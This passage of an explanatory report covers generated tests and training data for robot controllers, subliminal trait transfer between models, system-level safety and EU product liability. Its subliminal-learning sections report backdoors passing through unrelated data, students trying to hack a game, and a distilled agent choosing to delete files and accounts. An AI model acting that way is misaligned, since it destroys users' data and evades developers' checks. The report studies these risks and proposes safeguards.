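| Success on correctly drawn drawers | 90% | 80% |
| Success on wrongly drawn drawers, in the test | 90% | 0% |
| Success on the same drawers in reality | 0% | 80% |
| Overall, in the test | 90% | 64% |
| Overall, in reality | 72% | 80% |

The generated test scores the worse controller 26 points higher. Running more generated trials would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. Validating the test on controllers trained with real data might not reveal the problem either, because they would all lose points on the same drawers and the test could still rank them correctly. The controllers in the Veo study had learned from real demonstrations, so the study provides little evidence of how Veo would rate a controller trained on Veo's own videos.

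SimFoundry's results are consistent with an effect of this kind in a physics simulator. On the 13 tasks covered by its generated data, the simulated score was close to the real one for the original controller but 15 points too high for the retrained one. Some of this gap may be due to chance, and the experiment does not isolate which errors the controller had learned to rely on.

Some systems are designed to train and test a controller in the same simulated scene. *TwinAligner* (Fan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds a digital twin from smartphone pictures, collects demonstrations in it, trains a controller on them and then tests the controller in the same twin. To reduce the risk that training and testing share an error, it measures how real objects move. The robot hits an object so that it slides across the table, and a program adjusts the simulated friction, mass and centre of mass until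 the simulated object slides the same way. This can remove an error in the friction between a box and the table, but it may not reveal one in the friction between the box and the gripper's fingers, which matters more for lifting the box.

Developers can make shared faults less likely by testing with a generator with a different design and different training data. But two video models may still have learned from much of the same internet video, so developers also need some trials on a real robot.

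### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues use real trials to measure a simulator's error and subtract it. Their method, SureSim, starts with a large set of situations, such as different objects in different places. The simulator runs the controller in all of them, and the researchers repeat a random selection on the real robot. Let Y_i be the real score in situation i and f_i the simulated score in the same situation. With n real trials and N further simulated ones, the estimate of the real success rate is

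μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i) + (1/(n + N)) Σ f_i

The first sum covers only the n paired trials and gives the simulator's average error. The second covers all the simulated trials. Suppose the simulator runs 1,000 trials with a success rate of 48%, and the researchers repeat 50 of them on the robot. In those 50, the robot succeeds 60% of the time, while the simulated success rate is 50%. The simulated rate is therefore 10 points too low, and adding 10 points to 48% gives a corrected estimate of 58%. This is slightly below the 60% measured on the robot because the 50 selected situations were a little easier than average in simulation, with a success rate of 50% rather than 48%.

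The correction works even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the paired trials use the controller the researchers want to test. In the drawer example, paired trials would on average show that the test overrates the first controller by 18 points and underrates the second by 16.

Removing the bias does not by itself reduce the number of real trials needed. With n real trials and unlimited simulated ones, the variance of the estimate is Var(Y − f)/n, where Y is the real score and f is the simulated score. With real trials alone, it is Var(Y)/n. Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If the two scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, then Var(Y − f) = 2(1 − ρ)Var(Y), so simulation helps only if ρ is above 0.5.

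This ρ measures how well the simulator predicts in which situations a single controller will succeed. The correlations in the Veo, RoboWorld and HF-WM studies compare average results across several controllers. SureSim needs the first kind of prediction, which is much harder, so a test that ranks eight controllers perfectly could still be of no use to it.

Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They tested two controllers, one trained only to put a tomato on a plate and the other a fine-tuned version of π0. They used 60 paired trials at a time and gave partial credit.

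| Controller | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The savings are modest, and more simulation would not increase them much. In a test of π0 with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the estimate stopped getting more precise after about 5,000 because there were only 60 paired trials.

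In the last row, the robot's average score was 0.98 out of 1. It rarely failed, and the simulator could not predict when it would. The method may therefore help least when a controller is nearly ready for use, which is when developers most need to know about its remaining failures. These experiments used a physics simulator, and the researchers suggest trying the method with video world models, whose per-trial correlation could be higher or lower.

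### What still needs a real robot

Generated tests are now good enough for a first selection. A developer with 20 versions of a controller can discard the clearly bad ones and test only the best few on the real robot. Generated tests can also suggest which changes to a scene cause the most trouble and find dangerous situations worth rebuilding with props.

Researchers still need real trials to make the final choice between two similar controllers, to support any claim about how often a robot succeeds, and to test work with small objects and close contact. In one such case, Choromanski and colleagues show an object appearing from nowhere beside the gripper. Long tasks also need real trials, since the closed-loop tests lasted 8 and 30 seconds.

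Tests on real robots are also needed to show that a dangerous failure is rare. If a robot completes 300 independent trials without one, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A world model could generate 3,000 videos in a few days, but if it cannot generate a glass slipping from the gripper, none of the videos will include that failure, even if the real robot often drops glasses.

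## What risks does the combination add?

Joining systems creates several risks. If a video model cannot generate a slipping glass, for example, a controller trained on its videos never practises with one. Experiments have demonstrated some of these risks, mostly outside robotics, but others are supported only by argument.

### Gaps that pass down the chain

Suppose a developer is training a robot to carry dishes around people's homes, and one home in 100 contains a walking frame. The developer asks a language model to generate 1,000 kitchens, specifying the country, style and time of day but not who lives there. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to the walking frames at each stage of the pipeline.

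| Stage | What happens | Scenes with a recognisable walking frame |
|---|---|---|
| Real homes | One in 100 has a walking frame. | 10 in 1,000 |
| Language model | It mentions walking frames less often than they occur. | 4 in 1,000 |
| Image generator | It has learned from few photographs of them and draws half as odd chairs. | 2 in 1,000 |
| Filter | It passes 90% of ordinary scenes but only half of the unusual ones. | 1 in about 900 |

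The controller practises with a walking frame about a ninth as often as it would in real homes, although no single stage lost more than 60% of the walking frames.

Asking the language model for more walking frames would correct only the first loss. In LucidSim and RoboRender, the generated picture follows the simulator's depth map, so the simulated scene needs a walking frame too. If it has none, RoboRender's method could still draw one in a blank patch of the scene, but the simulated arm would pass through it.

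Researchers have measured similar gaps for tasks and objects. SimFoundry's generated data helped only with the tasks it covered, and a shortage of right-hand door handles in MolmoBot's training data may have contributed to its poor results on real doors. The walking frame example illustrates how such a gap could arise for people or homes that are rare in the data, but neither experiment examined these cases, so we can't tell from them how often it happens.

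### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can find out whether walking frames are missing by counting them, but counting doesn't help detect subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They trained a second student on lists from a copy that had not been told it loved an animal. When asked for its favourite animal,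 the first student tended to name the teacher's animal more often than the second did.

The effect can be large. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, versus 0.06% for the comparison student. Yet in the animal tests, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the two kinds of number list, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance. The effect varied widely. It was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, some animals became less popular, and one of the three models showed almost no change.

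*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills can also pass between models in this way, and so can a backdoor, which is a behaviour set off by a hidden trigger. In the backdoor test, student models trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, explain why it matters that teacher and student start from the same model. Let θ₀ be the parameters they share at the start. Fine-tuning the teacher to have the trait moves it to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change, with length 1, and ε is its size. If training on the teacher's numbers then changes the student's parameters by δ, the square of its distance from the teacher changes by

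‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

This is negative if δ points at least partly in the direction Δ and is small enough. The student then moves closer to the teacher and may acquire the trait, even though the numbers are unrelated to the trait. The same direction may have a quite different effect on a student that started from different parameters.

Most of the evidence fits this explanation. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number lists. A Qwen student trained on these lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another model family.

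Subliminal learning can still occur without a shared origin. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many small language models. Among students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of the same model. The median was 0.8 points when they had different starting values and a different order of training text, although one of these students gained 61 points.

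Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider subliminal learning fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they report finding it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues, however, found it in one small model after training all its parameters, so developers can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

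### Images, actions and robots

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, tested whether number lists could affect generated pictures. They trained a vision-language model on number lists from a copy of itself that was told to love cats, then used the trained model to interpret prompts in the image generator Qwen-Image. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the generator drew a cat 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. The increase for colours and art styles was less than one point. Lists from copies that hated cats also led to more pictures of cats, so the training mainly passed on the topic rather than the preference.

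This experiment is the closest of these to a composed pipeline, because training a language model on unrelated data changed the images a generator produced. But that language model was part of the image generator. In LucidSim, ChatGPT only sends written prompts to a separate image generator, and people can inspect those prompts.

Hatami and colleagues used pictures in the training task itself. The teacher models counted coloured shapes and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. The student models still picked up the teachers' preferences for animals and for facial features such as beards. In the animal test, the share of target choices rose by up to about 10 percentage points.

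The experiment most relevant to a robot's actions involves software agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an agent to prefer deleting files and accounts. They had it write plans for safe tasks, such as listing folders, and removed every plan that mentioned deletion. A student model trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase was a general effect of training on such plans. Results also varied across the three training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%. In another test, where the agent could look up information before acting, the general effect disappeared, but the student still destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

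None of these experiments used robot movements. LucidSim's language model, image generator and controller have different origins, which makes strong transfer between them less likely. The risk may grow as developers use one large model for several jobs. If one copy of Cosmos 3 generated demonstrations for another copy to imitate, the two would share an origin. It is an open question whether a habit such as gripping too hard could then pass through demonstrations of unrelated tasks.

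### Safe parts in an unsafe system

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, because accidents can result from interactions between parts that all work as specified. Approving each part separately therefore doesn't establish that the whole system is safe.

A pipeline like RoboRender's could produce such an accident, because the clutter its generator adds to the images does not exist in the simulator. Suppose a developer trains a robot for canteen kitchens this way, and the language model's prompts include cooks' hands resting on the worktop. The prompts are realistic, the generator draws convincing hands, the simulator computes the arm's movement correctly, and the controller imitates the demonstrations accurately. But in some demonstrations the arm passes through a hand, so the controller learns to ignore hands.

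This accident is hypothetical. It would require a mismatch between the generator's picture and the simulator's scene, unlike a badly specified reward, which can mislead a controller in a single simulator. Tests of the generator or the simulator alone would miss it, but a program that compared the objects the generator painted with the arm's path could detect it.

Similarly, people can deliberately misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*.

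### Who answers for an injury?

Suppose the canteen robot breaks a cook's finger in the European Union in September 2027. Four companies supplied the parts of the pipeline, and a fifth built the robot and sold it under its own name.

| Supplier | What its part did | What the supplier could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Wrote prompts with hands in them | Real kitchens have hands in them. |
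| Generator | Painted the hands | The pictures matched the prompts. |
| Simulator | Computed the arm's path | The simulated scene contained no hands. |
| Controller | Learned from the demonstrations | The controller reproduced them accurately. |

Product safety law places responsibility first on the robot maker. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines the manufacturer as whoever makes a machine, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. The robot maker must therefore meet the health and safety requirements for the complete robot, even if someone else trained its controller. These rules take effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a guide from the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP. They exclude many household appliances, so a home robot might come under different rules.

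The controller's supplier could have its own duties if its software counted as a "safety component", which must be sold separately and intended to reduce a risk. A controller for moving dishes probably does not qualify, but a separate program that stops the arm near people might. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the products that need outside assessment. The regulation's definitions do not explain that term, so it is unclear whether it covers a network that stops learning before sale.

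Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with the other suppliers. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, it requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to make written agreements with companies that supply models, tools or services for that system. The agreements must specify the necessary information and technical access. The Act's explanatory text, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* page, expressly mentions suppliers involved in training and testing. These would include suppliers of a generator or simulator that never becomes part of the robot.

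However, this rule no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply, and Article 25 is not one of them. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect. The list includes quality management and monitoring after sale, but not Article 25. The robot maker may therefore have to negotiate access to the generator's records by contract. The Omnibus also added fines for breaking Article 25(4) for the systems it still covers.

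The accident in September 2027 could happen before the new AI requirements apply. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements would still apply, and the manufacturer could use standards written for the AI Act to show that it had met them. If such standards are unavailable, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

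These laws govern product safety. The cook's compensation depends on liability law, and the contracts between the companies may decide how they share the cost. The language model, generator and simulator are not in the robot, so it may be harder to treat them as defective parts of it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the AI Act defines. If the robot maker compensated the cook, it would need evidence of where the hands came from to recover the money from a supplier.

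### Cheaper skills and less review

Automated pipelines can make robot training cheaper and some safety tests less dangerous. If data cost as little as MolmoBot's, a small company could afford to train a robot for an uncommon task, such as helping someone with an unusual disability.

But the speed of these pipelines limits how much people can check. V-Dreamer generates about 600 demonstrations an hour. If each lasts 20 seconds, more than three people would have to watch continuously to keep up. In practice, developers check a selection, such as the test tasks in RoboUniverse-10K.

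Reviewing a random sample often misses rare faults. If the arm passes through a hand in one demonstration in 1,000, a reviewer who watches 300 at random has about a 74% chance of seeing no cases. Searching the prompts for words such as "hand" or "cook" would find many more cases with less effort, but only if someone had thought of that hazard.

Low costs could also put many robots into use quickly. If 1,000 robots each perform 100 tasks a day and the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, they will have about ten dangerous failures a day. Because the robots run the same controller, they also share its flaws.

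Organisations will need clearer ways to test world models and establish accountability for them, according to a 2026 World Economic Forum report on emerging technologies quoted by The Sociable. The report also forecasts changes to jobs that depend on skilled physical judgement in logistics, construction, manufacturing and elder care. These forecasts do not establish how quickly robots will take over such work.

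### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Developers can record how each demonstration was produced, including the prompt, model versions, simulator settings and filter's decision. In the canteen case, they could then find the demonstrations with painted hands, remove them and retrain the controller. The evidence that such records help is indirect. In a study of language-model agents rather than robots, Chen and colleagues found that full records made it easier to identify the agent responsible for a failure.

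Developers can also use records to check whether two models share an origin, which matters because using models from different families greatly reduced subliminal transfer in most of the experiments. Filtering individual samples was less effective. In Dang and colleagues' study, neither a keyword filter nor a language model that audited the plans prevented transfer. But in three runs, the filter kept only 64, 127 and 245 of 400 plans from the biased teachers, compared with at least 397 from the control teachers. Monitoring rejection rates would therefore have warned a developer of a problem, even though no single remaining plan would have done so.

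Another option is to inspect the trained model itself. Amjith and colleagues developed a method that converts the changes in a model's parameters into related words. It identified nearly every student's trait, including traits that did not appear in generated pictures. The method may be less useful for a robot controller, because a habit of moving too forcefully may not correspond to any word.

Using fixed model versions prevents a supplier's update from changing the training data unnoticed. Developers should also keep a copy of the model where the licence allows it. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments on OpenAI's models because the company no longer offered the necessary fine-tuning service, though their experience does not show that fixed versions prevent accidents. A developer who replaces any part of the pipeline needs to test the whole pipeline again.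 Under the Machinery Regulation, a software change to a finished robot can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard that requires new protective measures.

Tests also have to match the conditions of use. Nief and colleagues trained one student model to favour wolves while a standard opening instruction was present. It named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. A safety test that omitted the instruction would have missed most of the effect.

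Staged trials expose people to a robot only after it has passed less dangerous tests. The canteen robot could start in simulation, then work around rubber hands, then run slowly under supervision, and finally enter a few kitchens. Earlier experiments suggest that different stages catch different faults. Eureka's controller for a robot dog did well in simulation but did not make the real robot walk, and tests with props confirmed several hazards that Google's Veo had predicted. Neither experiment measured how many injuries staged trials prevent.

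A limited number of trials cannot rule out rare failures, so the robot maker could also limit the arm's force with a mechanism independent of the controller. This would reduce the harm from a collision even if the controller had learned to ignore hands.
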